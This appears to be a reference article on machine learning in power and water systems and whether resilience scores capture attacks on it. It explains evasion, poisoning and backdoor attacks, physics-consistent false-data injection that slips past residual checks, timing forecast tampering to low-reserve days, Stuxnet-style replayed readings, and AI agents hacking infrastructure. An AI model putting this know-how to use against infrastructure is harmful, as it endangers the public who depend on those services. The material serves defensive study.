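# Stress-testing machine learning in critical infrastructure: can resilience metrics capture AI-enabled attacks?

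## Machine learning in infrastructure and the attacks it faces

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a society. Their operators have for years used machine learning (ML), which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Attackers can target this software. Engineers who study how infrastructure copes with disruption use a resilience score, which is calculated from how much service a system loses in a disturbance and how fast the service comes back. It is an open question whether such a score would also reflect an attack on the ML.

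A grid operator may schedule the next day's power stations using a machine learning model that forecasts demand. The model uses temperatures from an outside weather service because people run their air conditioning on hot days. If an attacker alters those temperatures to make the next day look mild, the model might forecast a peak of 40,000 megawatts when demand will really reach 42,000, and the operator will have too few stations ready. The resilience score falls if the operator has to cut off some customers, but stays perfect if spare stations start in time to cover the gap, even though the tampering and the forecast error are the same. To know whether the score would show the danger, the operator therefore has to check which disturbances were used to calculate it and whether they included this kind of tampering.

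### The control loop

A power grid or a water plant is a cyber-physical system, in which computers measure and control a physical process through sensors, networks and actuators. In *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021) distinguish such systems from ordinary networks of connected devices by their feedback, meaning that measurements of the process determine what the equipment does next.

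In a typical grid control loop, sensors measure voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers, and a network carries the readings to a control centre. The readings are noisy and some never arrive, so a program called a state estimator computes the voltages across the grid that best fit the available readings. A controller compares that estimate with the target and issues commands. Actuators such as breakers and generator valves carry out the commands, the flows change, and the sensors measure the change. Human operators watch the loop on screens and can overrule it. A water plant has the same kind of loop with tank levels and pumps, often without a formal state estimator.

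An ML component is a trained model that does one job inside this larger system. Its inputs come from the sensors and the network, and its output goes to the controller, the operator or the security software. These connections create a wide attack surface. According to *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023), an attacker can influence the model indirectly by tampering with a sensor or network traffic, and many older devices on these networks have weak security.

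### Three jobs for ML components

Forecasting models predict demand, wind and solar output, or prices, usually hours or days ahead. The forecast determines which power stations will be available before the control loop has to respond to actual demand. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the engineering society IEEE, lists what an attack on each kind of model could cause. For forecasting, it lists incorrect generation scheduling and reserve planning.

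A model used for control may issue commands itself, so a bad output can cause a physical action within seconds. Or it may only recommend an action, such as opening a switch to relieve an overloaded line, which gives an operator the chance to reject it.

Anomaly detectors monitor measurements or network traffic for signs of failing equipment or of an intruder. A detector moves no valves, so an attacker who blinds one causes no loss of service until something else goes wrong and nobody notices. False alarms do harm too. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, the agencies warn that mistaken alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators into further errors. (Operational technology is the trade's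 name for the computers that run physical equipment.)

The agencies write that ML and statistical modelling have been part of infrastructure engineering "for many years". They place predictive models at every operational level, from field devices up to the supervision of a whole site, and large language models mostly in the business offices. Their examples include models that detect early signs of equipment trouble, models that predict when a machine will need maintenance, and small pre-trained models that run on some modern local controllers. Forecasting and equipment monitoring can fairly be called routine, but the list mixes established uses with potential ones and has no adoption figures, so it is unclear how widespread they are.

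Detectors for falsified grid measurements are further from everyday use. Zografopoulos and colleagues treat them as an active research area and caution that detectors validated only in idealised models often fail under real conditions, with noise, delays and protection equipment.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and hold that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. Nine months after that advice, Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, wrote that companies were moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Early adopters were deploying AI controllers, and some were exploring AI agents, which plan and act on their own, for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company with a commercial interest in such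 warnings, and the article gives no count of deployments. Models that advise operators are probably spreading, while models that control a grid by themselves remain mainly confined to research and a few early adopters.

In all three jobs, the damage from an attack depends only partly on the accuracy of the model under attack. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that resilience is a property of the whole system and arises from how hardware, software and people interact. An attack that causes a large forecasting error in a grid with ample reserves may do less damage than one that causes a small control error in a grid with none.

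### How attackers make a model err

An attack on an ML component is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or parameters to cause the model to make mistakes. The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts them first by when they happen (NIST, 2025).

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input at run time and leaves the model itself unchanged. The doctored weather data is a crude case. In the form that researchers study most, the attacker calculates a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer while the input still looks normal. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues describe a tank of sulfuric acid that overflows while slightly altered flow readings keep the anomaly detector from raising an alarm.

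Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or changes records in the training data, or tampers with the model's parameters directly, for instance through a supplier. Models in infrastructure drift out of date as plants and customers change, so CISA tells operators to update them regularly. Each update gives attackers another chance to introduce falsified records, which makes infrastructure particularly vulnerable. A poisoned model also errs from its first day in service, so operators may have no period of normal performance to compare it with.

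In a backdoor attack, the attacker arranges the training so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger, a certain pattern, appears in its input, and then makes the error the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the test data doesn't contain the pattern. According to NIST, the attacker normally needs control over both the training data and the later inputs, though control over the source code can also be enough.

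Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. In these, the attacker might know the model's structure but not its parameters. Attackers with little knowledge can still succeed. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attacker who cannot query the model can train a substitute, attack that, and then use the same attack on the target.

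White-box tests, which give the attacker full knowledge of the model, are meant to show how a system fares against the worst possible opponent. They are poor evidence of what an outsider could do. Wang and colleagues excluded white-box attacks from their survey of attacks because they judged them less feasible in real cyber-physical systems. A white-box test of a grid's model can measure a weakness, but it doesn't measure how likely someone is to exploit it.

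### What physics does to the attacker

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change any pixel a little without contradicting the pixels around it. Grid measurements are harder to change undetected because they have to obey the laws of electricity, and operators have software that checks whether they do.

The standard check uses the state estimator. Write z for the list of readings that arrive, x̂ for the estimated state of the grid, and h(x̂) for the readings that the grid would produce if that estimate were exactly right. The mismatch, or residual, is

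r = ‖z − h(x̂)‖

and the software flags bad data when r exceeds a set threshold. Imagine a junction where one line brings in 100 megawatts and two lines carry away 60 and 40. If someone changes the 40 to 55, then 15 megawatts have come from nowhere. No possible state of the grid fits all three readings, and the residual goes up. To stay hidden, the attacker needs a set of false readings that agree with one another.

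Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a comparison that applies the same simple attack method, borrowed from image recognition, to an image classifier and to an ML detector of falsified grid measurements. Against the image classifier, the success rate rose quickly as the changes became stronger, while the picture hardly looked different. Against the grid detector, the success rate stayed low, and the residual passed the alarm threshold before the attack became effective.

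Researchers then designed attacks that satisfy the grid's physical constraints from the outset and evade both the ML detector and the older check. The more reliably these attacks evade detection, the less of their intended physical effect they tend to achieve, so the constraints make attacks harder but don't prevent them. A patient intruder can also study grid monitoring for months, because it runs continuously.

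It also protects some ML components much better than others. The residual check covers electrical measurements but not weather feeds, and a temperature three degrees too low does not violate any law of circuits. The operator can compare it with a second weather service or with yesterday's figures, but a careful attacker can keep the change within the range of ordinary forecast error. Zografopoulos and colleagues count weather feeds, market data and cloud services among the inputs of electricity price forecasting, and warn that errors from unchecked inputs can carry through to bidding, scheduling and reliability decisions. On this reasoning, the forecast in the opening example is among the easier targets, even though it is further from the switches than a controller.

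### Two meanings of "AI-enabled attack"

People use "AI-enabled attack" to mean either an attack that uses AI or an attack that targets an AI system. US government guidelines published by CISA in April 2024 distinguish the two and categorize design failures separately, SecurityWeek reported. An AI-conducted attack is one that someone plans or carries out with AI against any part of the infrastructure, whether or not the target contains ML. For example, an AI agent might break into the controller of an old pump. Such agents are improving, according to research reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). A person can also attack an ML system without using AI, such as by falsifying a weather feed that the system relies on.

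"AI-enabled attack" covers both attacks on ML components and attacks conducted by AI. A single incident can be both, for example if an attacker has an AI agent prepare the falsified weather data. But a resilience score must capture different things for each. When an ML component is attacked, it is hard to trace how a wrong output leads to lost service. An AI-conducted attack may do familiar damage, but faster, more often or in more places at once.

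### The record so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack on a deployed ML component that interrupted an infrastructure service. The prominent real-world evasion cases that NIST discusses come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection, and they are much cruder than the laboratory attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks or with pictures and videos of other people. A man in New Jersey allegedly used wigs to get fake driving licences verified.

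Attackers have hit infrastructure by routes other than machine learning. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe the intrusions that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, ransomware at energy companies, and serious flaws in widely used solar inverters. They report no manipulated model in any of these cases. Lee adds a coordinated attack on distributed energy equipment in Poland in December 2025. It hit the kind of management systems that companies now want AI to optimise, but Lee does not mention tampering with any machine learning.

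It is debatable how reassuring the lack of documented cases is. Attackers may have had easier ways in, and few models have had direct control of anything. Attacks may also have gone unrecognised. Lee writes that too many operators cannot tell whether an incident was caused by an attack, a malfunction or a mistake, because they collect too little data from their industrial systems. An attack through a forecast would be especially easy to miss, since forecasts are often wrong for innocent reasons. Without a documented case, anyone studying how such an attack would affect the service has to rely on simulations and test facilities.

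## How resilience is measured

Simulations and test facilities record how much service a system delivers minute by minute. Engineers turn that record into a resilience score so they can compare two systems, or one system before and after an upgrade. The score leaves out much of the record, so it matters how engineers calculate it.

### Reliability, robustness, security

Resilience is the ability to withstand a disturbance, keep the service going, recover and adapt. Definitions differ in whether they mention attacks. *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (Collier, Panwar and colleagues, 2015) uses a definition from the US National Academy of Sciences that covers "adverse events" of any kind. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, explicitly includes attacks and compromises in *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring* (2021).

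Reliability is the probability that a system runs for a given time without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, reliability over a time t is e^(−λt), so a pump that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 97.6% chance of getting through the next day. In *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats*, Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to mobile networks. They give the AI software its own failure rate, which counts wrong classifications and adversarial inputs as failures. The formula assumes that failures are random and independent, and they acknowledge that coordinated attacks break that assumption. It also covers only the time before the first failure, so a grid that fails once in thirty years and then stays dark for a month counts as very reliable, though few people would call it resilient.

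Robustness is how little performance changes while inputs are disturbed. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, Farooq and Zhu (2026) associate robustness with defences against known or statistically likely stresses, such as a standby route for an expected equipment failure.

Security is mostly about keeping attackers out. In *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, Kott and Linkov (2021) assume that attackers will sometimes get in, and use "resilience" only for what happens afterward. They warn that protective software can reduce resilience, because each added mechanism gives attackers another target and may interfere with the others.

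In the forecasting example, a secure operator would have rejected the doctored temperatures, and a robust model would have changed its forecast only slightly. A resilient grid would have kept its customers supplied despite the wrong forecast.

### The performance curve

A performance curve plots the level of service before, during and after a disturbance. Service might be measured in megawatts supplied, litres of water treated per hour or the share of data packets that arrive. Typically the line runs flat at the normal level, falls when the disturbance hits, stays low for a while and climbs back.

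Engineers read several quantities off the curve. The depth of loss is the distance from normal service to the lowest point. The time to the lowest point shows how long operators had to react before service was at its worst. Recovery time runs from the start of the disturbance, or in some definitions from its detection, until service settles again. The area between the normal level and the curve is the total service lost, which combines depth and duration. The final level can be lower than the original if some equipment is beyond repair, or higher if the operator improved the system while rebuilding it.

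Farooq and Zhu measure the time from the start of a disruption to its detection separately from the repair time that follows. Measuring them separately helps when analyzing attacks, because a careful attacker can delay detection without making the loss deeper.

The curve comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues published a framework for the seismic resilience of communities, in which an earthquake damages infrastructure at once and repairs restore it gradually. The lost area is therefore roughly a triangle. A short vertical side indicates robust infrastructure, and a steep slope indicates rapid recovery.

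A triangle fits a storm less well, because a storm may keep damaging power lines for hours and repair crews may have to wait for it to pass. Later work replaced the triangle with a trapezoid, which *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes as having a falling side, a degraded plateau and a rising side. The usual measures of the trapezoid are its rate of decline, depth, time on the plateau, rate of recovery and area.

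### One number for the whole curve

The most common score is the average level of service over a period, divided by the normal level:

R = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(t)/F_N dt

Here F(t) is the actual service at time t, F_N is normal service and T is the length of the period. An undisturbed system scores 1, and one that delivers no service throughout the period scores 0.

Take a utility whose normal service is 100 units. Over 24 hours it would normally deliver 2,400 unit-hours. In a deep outage, its service drops to 60 for two hours and then climbs back in a straight line over the next four. The two hours at the bottom cost 40 × 2 = 80 unit-hours, and the recovery costs half of 40 × 4, which is another 80. The total loss is 160. In a long shortage, its service is 16 units below normal for ten hours and then returns at once, so the loss is again 160. Both days score

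R = 1 − 160/2,400 = 0.933

Customers are unlikely to consider the two days equally bad. The deep outage might have stopped a water plant's pumps, while the operator might have got through the long shortage by asking a few factories to use less. The score does not reflect this difference, but other quantities from the same two curves do.

| | Deep outage | Long shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 40 units | 16 units |
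| Time until service is normal again | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time below 90 units | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Time below 80 units | 4 hours | none |
| Service lost | 160 unit-hours | 160 unit-hours |
| R over 24 hours | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| R from start of disturbance to full recovery | 0.733 | 0.840 |

Farooq and Zhu define downtime as the time that service spends below an acceptable level, so the result depends on the choice of level. If the level is 80 units, only the deep outage counts as downtime. If it is 90, the long shortage has twice as much downtime as the deep outage.

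The score also depends on the period over which service is averaged. Over a week, either event scores 0.990, which makes the loss look negligible. Strzoda and colleagues average only from the start of the disturbance to full recovery. This gives the two events different scores, but it can also give slower repairs a higher score. If recovery from the deep outage took ten hours instead of four, the loss would grow from 160 to 280 unit-hours, yet the score would rise from 0.733 to 0.767, because the average would include more hours of nearly normal service. With a fixed period of 24 hours, the slower recovery correctly lowers the score, to 0.883.

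A measure can also weight the loss by its consequences. In Farooq and Zhu's version, each moment has its own weight per unit of lost service, which reflects harms such as a contract penalty or the risk to a patient who depends on a remote medical service. The same loss can therefore score differently at the evening peak and at four in the morning. If every hour has the same weight, however, the deep outage and the long shortage still get the same score.

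### Ratings by experts

All of these calculations need a curve, and there is no attack curve for a plant that nobody has attacked or tested. In *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023) divide the field roughly into experimental measurements and expert assessments. Their main example of an expert assessment is the cyber-resilience matrix, which Igor Linkov and colleagues published in 2013.

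The matrix has sixteen cells. One side lists what a system has to do about an incident: plan for it, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. The other side lists four domains. The physical domain is the equipment, and the information domain is the data and how the system stores and uses them. The cognitive domain is how people make sense of the situation and decide, and the social domain is how they are organised and communicate. Experts rate each cell. For a water plant, "absorb" in the physical domain might be measured by how many hours the tanks last with the pumps off, and "recover" in the information domain by whether the plant keeps clean copies of its control software.

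The ratings can use different kinds of metrics. Collier and colleagues, who discuss the approach for industrial control systems, distinguish natural metrics, such as the cost of downtime in dollars, from constructed ones, such as a scale from 1 to 10 on which experts have defined each step. A proxy metric measures something related to what assessors want to know. For example, the number of users with administrator rights can stand in for how easily an intruder could gain access. MITRE has a catalogue of such metrics and a template for defining them, so that assessors can repeat each other's work.

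A grid covers preparation and training, which don't appear on a curve until something goes wrong. Experts can fill it in while the plant is still being designed, but they can also do so without testing anything. Kott and Linkov consider such assessments necessary for decisions but refuse to call them measurements. Collier and colleagues, drawing on work by Pfleeger and Cunningham, give reasons to be careful with any rating of security: nobody can test every state of a system, attackers keep inventing new methods, and people tend to underestimate their own chance of becoming a target.

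### An attack on a simulated vehicle

The clearest early experiment on cyberattacks comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Kott, then its chief scientist, and Linkov had proposed measuring resilience like a property of a material. A laboratory tests a metal's resistance to fatigue by bending a sample repeatedly under a known load until it breaks. In Kott and Linkov's version, the laboratory gives a system a representative mission, applies a cyberattack of a known type and strength, and records how much of the mission the system still accomplishes, then varies the attack and repeats the trial.

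They also say that a good measurement should give about the same result when repeated, and similar results for similar missions. Stronger defences should normally raise the result and stronger attacks should lower it. They acknowledge that the analogy is incomplete, because a bending load has a unit but there is no agreed way to state the strength of a cyberattack.

*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an inexpensive test of this kind, built for a light military vehicle. A video-game engine simulated the vehicle and the terrain, and exchanged signals with real electronic control units from a Toyota security test kit. The attack targeted a controller for the engine's cooling fan, which the researchers simulated in software. They also simulated the effects of malware rather than using real malware.

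In the scenario, malware prevents the controller from switching the fan off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which reduces the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The vehicle keeps driving, but less efficiently. Defensive software monitors the coolant temperature and waits to confirm that an odd reading persists. It then reinstalls the controller's firmware, which disables the controller for 20 seconds.

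Each run lasted 800 seconds. The researchers started the attack at 283 seconds in one scenario and at 619 seconds in another, and compared fuel efficiency with an undisturbed run. The area under the fuel-efficiency curve was 10.76% smaller for the earlier attack and 11.42% smaller for the later one. These percentages cover only the period in which the attacked and undisturbed runs differed, so the percentage loss over the full 800 seconds was smaller. The effects appeared about 24 seconds after the earlier attack began and 50 seconds after the later one. These delays are approximate because the researchers smoothed the fuel data with a 72-second moving average.

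They then fitted an equation from the companion paper by Kott and colleagues to the data:

dF/dt = (F_N − F)B − FM

M is the impact of the attack, and B is the impact of the defences, which include physical features of the vehicle as well as software. The term FM means that the attack removes a fixed fraction of the remaining service each second. The term (F_N − F)B means that the defences restore a fixed fraction of the missing service each second. Damage therefore slows as less service remains, and recovery slows as service approaches normal.

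To fit the model, the researchers assumed that the attack acted alone until a switching time and the defences acted alone afterwards, so they did not account for an attack that continues during the recovery. M was 0.008 in both scenarios, meaning that the modelled attack removed 0.8% of the remaining service per second. B was 0.048 for the attack at 283 seconds and 0.046 for the attack at 619 seconds, meaning that the modelled defences restored nearly 5% of the missing service per second. The switch came about 100 seconds after the damage began.

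The same attack gave nearly the same values at two different times, which is encouraging given Kott and Linkov's demand for repeatability. But Ellis and colleagues tested only one type of attack against one defence. They didn't vary the strength of either, so the experiment can't show whether the score moves in the right direction when the attack or defence gets stronger or weaker. Fuel efficiency is also only loosely connected to the mission, since a supply vehicle that wastes some fuel for a few minutes probably still arrives.

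### Why the area says little about causes

Kott and colleagues developed their equation because an area score adds up everything that happened in a run and reveals little about the processes behind it. A severe attack on a well-defended vehicle can reduce service as much as a mild attack on a poorly defended one, so a developer who sees the score improve can't tell whether the defences got better or the attack was weaker.

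The equation can produce such a case, with equal areas but different values of M and B. Suppose an attack with M = 0.01 acts for 100 seconds, after which defences with B = 0.05 take over and complete the recovery. The vehicle loses the equivalent of about 49 seconds of normal service. An attack of the same length but half the strength causes the same loss if the defences have a B of only 0.014.

Estimating M and B from a real curve is harder. In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023) generated artificial data from a version of the model in which the attack weakens and the defences strengthen over time. They then tried to recover the values they had put in. The fitted curve followed the data well, but some of the estimates were far off. The estimated rate at which the attack weakened was 0.52, when the true value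 was 0.007. Quite different combinations of attack and defence can therefore produce curves that nobody can tell apart with the available data.

Even exact values of M and B would not identify an attacker. A fan relay jammed by wear could reduce fuel efficiency in the same way as malware that keeps the fan running, producing the same performance curve. An engineer would have to inspect the relay and the controller's software to find the cause.

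### Composite indices

If a single area leaves out too much, engineers can combine several measures. Farooq and Zhu convert each measure to a common scale and take a weighted average. The measures can include service lost, detection time, recovery time and availability. For mobile networks, they add measures such as the share of time that delays stay within a contractual limit.

The choice of weights can determine which disruption scores better. Suppose an index scores depth by the lowest level of service, and duration by the share of the day without disturbance. The deep outage gets 0.60 for depth and 0.75 for duration, and the long shortage gets 0.84 and 0.58. With equal weights, the long shortage scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.68. If duration gets 80% of the weight, the deep outage scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.63. Farooq and Zhu say that the choice of weights must be transparent for this reason.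 They also suggest using resilience measures as the reward for training network controllers. A bad choice of weights would then affect how the network behaves.

For missions with several objectives, Ellis and colleagues propose combining scores with the root mean square instead of adding them. With two equally important objectives, full success in one and complete failure in the other give √((1² + 0²)/2) = 0.71. This score would overstate how well a grid had performed if it supplied all of its factories and none of its hospitals.

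The meaning of an index can also shift within a single paper. Lizos and colleagues define resilience as an area score and require it to be at least 0.85. They later apply the same threshold to a composite index, whose components they describe in two ways and whose weights they don't give. They simulated mobile networks under traffic floods, false sensor data and poisoned anomaly detectors. The index settled at around 0.9 with their defences and varied around 0.75 with conventional ones. Their defences may well have helped, since fewer packets were lost and delays were shorter, but without the weights readers can't convert the 0.15 gap into an amount of lost service.

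### Learning how much damage a system can take

A score from one run covers only one disturbance. *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) instead estimates how much damage a system can take before it stops meeting its requirements. Each machine's damage is a number from 0 (full working order) to 1 (complete failure). The "resilience capacity" is the set of all combinations of damage levels under which the system still meets every requirement, and the score is that set's share of all possible combinations.

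Their case is a model of a production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. The researchers inject a combination of degradations, and an optimisation program with nearly 5,000 variables checks whether the line could still fill its weekly orders. They can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so they train a classifier on the results to predict the rest. For each new test, they choose a combination about which the classifier is most uncertain, usually near the edge of the tolerable region. The classifier was right in 82% of test cases after 1,281 tests and in 90% after 2,561. A simpler method that used random sampling reached 50% and 71%. The optimisation check is somewhat optimistic, because a combination can pass it even when no workable schedule exists.

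To reduce the number of tests, the method assumes that less damage never causes a greater loss of service. This is reasonable for worn machines but doubtful for ML components. If a forecasting model breaks down completely, the operator will notice and switch to a fallback, such as a forecast based on last week's demand. If the model is only moderately wrong, the operator may keep trusting it and lose more service. The score also gives every combination the same weight, whereas an attacker would look for the worst one they could cause.

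### Finding the stages automatically

Recovery time, time on the plateau and any average over the disturbance depend on where an analyst marks the beginning and end of each stage, so two analysts may get different scores from the same curve. Strzoda and colleagues trained classifiers to mark the stages.

Researchers simulated 457 disruptions of wireless networks, in which one, two or three of four base stations or access points failed for 20 or 40 seconds. They trained classifiers on four-fifths of the runs to label each moment as normal operation, absorption or recovery. On the remaining runs, one of the best classifiers had F1 scores of 99% for normal operation, 98% for absorption and 74% for recovery. Both missed and false labels lower an F1 score. Recovery was the hardest to label because service at the start of a recovery often looks just like service during the disruption.

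The researchers then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to 270 simulated runs of an airport in severe weather. For the two best methods, the average error in R rose from under 1% to about 10%. Queues at the airport built up gradually, so the classifiers missed the early part of the disruption, when service was still close to normal. Leaving out that part made the average too low. The estimate of total service lost was still within 2% on average, because little service was lost in the part the classifiers missed.

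An attacker who degrades a service slowly would presumably cause the same kind of error, but Strzoda and colleagues didn't test any attacks. The disruptions they studied were equipment failures and bad weather, one at a time, and performance always returned to its old level. They nevertheless argue that the method is threat-agnostic (it assesses resilience without specifying what causes the disturbance) because it needs only the record of performance.

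## Why resilience frameworks leave attackers out

Engineers usually mean "threat-agnostic" as praise. In *Threat-agnostic resilience*, Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can foresee every threat to infrastructure, so engineers should assess whether a system can maintain its essential functions in any disturbance. Co-author Igor Linkov had earlier proposed measuring resilience with controlled cyberattacks, so the argument doesn't come from overlooking attackers.

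### The case for ignoring the cause

Conventional planners start from a list of hazards, such as a flood of a certain height or a storm of a certain strength, and prepare the system for each. Trump and colleagues object that such a list leaves out new threats, combinations of threats, and failures that spread from one system to another. One of their examples is the 2021 Texas power crisis, when extreme cold hit gas supply and electricity generation at the same time, and each depended on the other. Assessments that take one hazard at a time tend to miss this kind of weakness.

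The argument is at least as strong for cyberattacks. Attackers keep inventing methods, so an operator who prepares only for known attacks may be unable to cope with new ones. Operators also have to restore supply before anyone knows what went wrong. A standby forecast based on last week's demand is useful whether the ML model failed because of tampering, a software bug or a broken data link.

Trump and colleagues therefore recommend five design features that should help in almost any disturbance. Engineers can assess them before anything has gone wrong.

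| Feature | Example in a water utility | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Crews can isolate and replace one section while the rest keeps running | How clearly the network divides into clusters with few links between them |
| Distributedness | Several local plants treat the water, so no single site is indispensable | How much the network depends on its most central points |
| Redundancy | A spare pump starts when another fails | Spare components as a share of all components |
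| Diversity | Pipes are made of different materials | The Shannon index, explained below |
| Plasticity | Pumps, valves and tanks can change how they work together | The range, speed and cost of possible reconfigurations |

The Shannon index comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species. If p_i is the share of type i in the whole, the index is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

A grid that draws equally on four sources of power has an index of 1.39. If one source supplies 85% and the others 5% each, the index is only 0.59. An engineer can see that the second grid is more exposed without predicting what might disable its largest source. But the index counts only the types the engineer chose to count. If the operator schedules all four sources with the same forecasting model, the first grid still has an index of 1.39, although a single doctored forecast could affect all of it.

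Redundancy has a similar limit, as Trump and colleagues acknowledge, because duplicates don't protect against a failure they share. If two pumps each fail on 1% of days for unrelated reasons, both fail on about one day in 10,000. But two copies of a forecasting model that read the same doctored temperatures are wrong together every time. Replacing one copy with a different model would help only if the new model didn't depend on those temperatures.

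The paper is a proposal and uses no data. Its graph of how each feature improves the performance curve is an illustration, and its authors concede that an index of plasticity is hard to define and validate. They also warn that the features can conflict, since a very diverse system is harder to repair with standard modules.

Trump and colleagues' argument supports a way of building systems better than a way of scoring them. A spare pump is useful whatever disabled the first one, but engineers can't score resilience without a disturbance, because the performance curve would stay flat. The disturbance comes in the fourth step of the procedure, when engineers stress-test the system after identifying its critical functions, matching them to design features and choosing metrics. The procedure allows for predefined threat scenarios, but the stressors that Trump and colleagues name are random failures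 of nodes and links, heatwaves, floods and droughts. A score from those tests describes how the system copes with accidents and weather.

### Four assumptions

Such a score could still capture AI-enabled attacks if they resembled accidents and weather in every way that affects the calculation. This requires four assumptions. The list is this reference's own analysis of how the scores are calculated and does not come from Trump and colleagues.

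1. The score ranks disturbances by the harm they do to the service.
2. Error in an ML component tracks loss of service.
3. The performance record is truthful and shows when trouble began.
4. Recovery proceeds without further interference.

A storm that cuts off 1% of a city's electricity demand will usually cut off about 1% of the hospitals' demand, because where branches fall has little to do with who uses the power. An attacker who can open individual switches could cut off the same 1% by targeting only hospitals and water pumps. Average service is 0.99 of normal in both cases, so the average doesn't show which users lost power.

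An attacker can also do harm that the chosen measure of service doesn't capture. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a disgruntled employee in Australia took control of 150 sewage pumping stations. Over three months, a million litres of untreated sewage ran into storm drains and local waterways. If the utility had measured its service by the number of homes with working drains, its score might barely have changed.

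**Error and loss.** To include an ML component in a threat-agnostic test, engineers have to represent its failure in some general way, and the obvious choice is the size of its error. For a storm this is reasonable. Extreme weather makes forecasts worse and breaks equipment at the same time, so large errors and large losses tend to come together. An attacker can separate them, because the loss also depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. In the simplest case,

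unserved demand = max(0, forecast shortfall − available reserve)

A demand forecast that is 2,000 megawatts too low leaves no customers without power if 2,500 megawatts stand in reserve, but if the reserve has shrunk to 500 megawatts, an error of only 800 leaves 300 megawatts of demand unserved. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can wait for a day with little reserve, when a smaller error is enough to cause an outage and is also harder to notice. Forecasts that are too high waste money on idle power stations but don't directly cut anyone off.

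Resilience frameworks assume a truthful record of how a system performed. A storm can destroy a meter, but a destroyed meter doesn't keep sending plausible readings, and the weather service knows when the wind picked up. Malware, however, can forge the readings. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on resilient cyber-physical systems, describes how the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from Iranian uranium centrifuges. It then replayed them to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds, so a performance curve drawn from the operators' screens would have been flat.

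The starting point for recovery time can be uncertain even when every reading is correct. Suppose an attacker poisons a forecasting model's training data in January, the model makes its first bad forecast in June, and customers first lose power in July. Recovery time could reasonably be measured from any of the three months. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues add that operators may mistake such attacks for ordinary faults, in which case nobody looks for the January poisoning.

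Resilience frameworks tend to assume that recovery is undisturbed. A second storm may hit while crews are still repairing the damage from the first, but its timing doesn't depend on their progress. An attacker can keep access to the network and strike again once service returns, or attack the fallback that the operator has just switched to.

Ukraine's power grid shows what an opponent that learns can do, although none of the known attacks on it targeted ML. Bagchi and colleagues report that the country greatly strengthened its grid after the malware attack of 2015, and that the grid at first withstood Russia's wartime attacks surprisingly well. In 2024 and 2025, the attackers used what they had learned from the earlier defences and combined cyberattacks with strikes on power plants and gas facilities. This left the grid with about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity. The later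 attacks were also heavier, so learning explains only part of the decline. A resilience score based on the first months of the war would have greatly overestimated how well the grid would withstand the later attacks.

### Three fields with different opponents

Control engineers, security researchers and ML researchers all study parts of this problem, but they start from different ideas of what can go wrong. In the standard control model that Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues present, the sensor readings at step k are

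y_k = Cx_k + v_k

Here x_k is the state of the plant, C converts that state into readings, and v_k is random noise with an average of zero. This noise mostly cancels out when readings are averaged. If single readings are typically off by 10 megawatts, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by 1 megawatt. But if an attacker adds 5 megawatts to every reading, the average stays 5 megawatts too high however many readings the engineer collects.

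Some control methods guarantee stability against any disturbance up to a certain size. The guarantee also covers malicious disturbances, as long as the attacker stays below that limit. Bulusu writes that control engineers typically assume that noise and delay stay within known limits and that the plant changes smoothly, while security researchers assume a strategic opponent who may break any of these assumptions.

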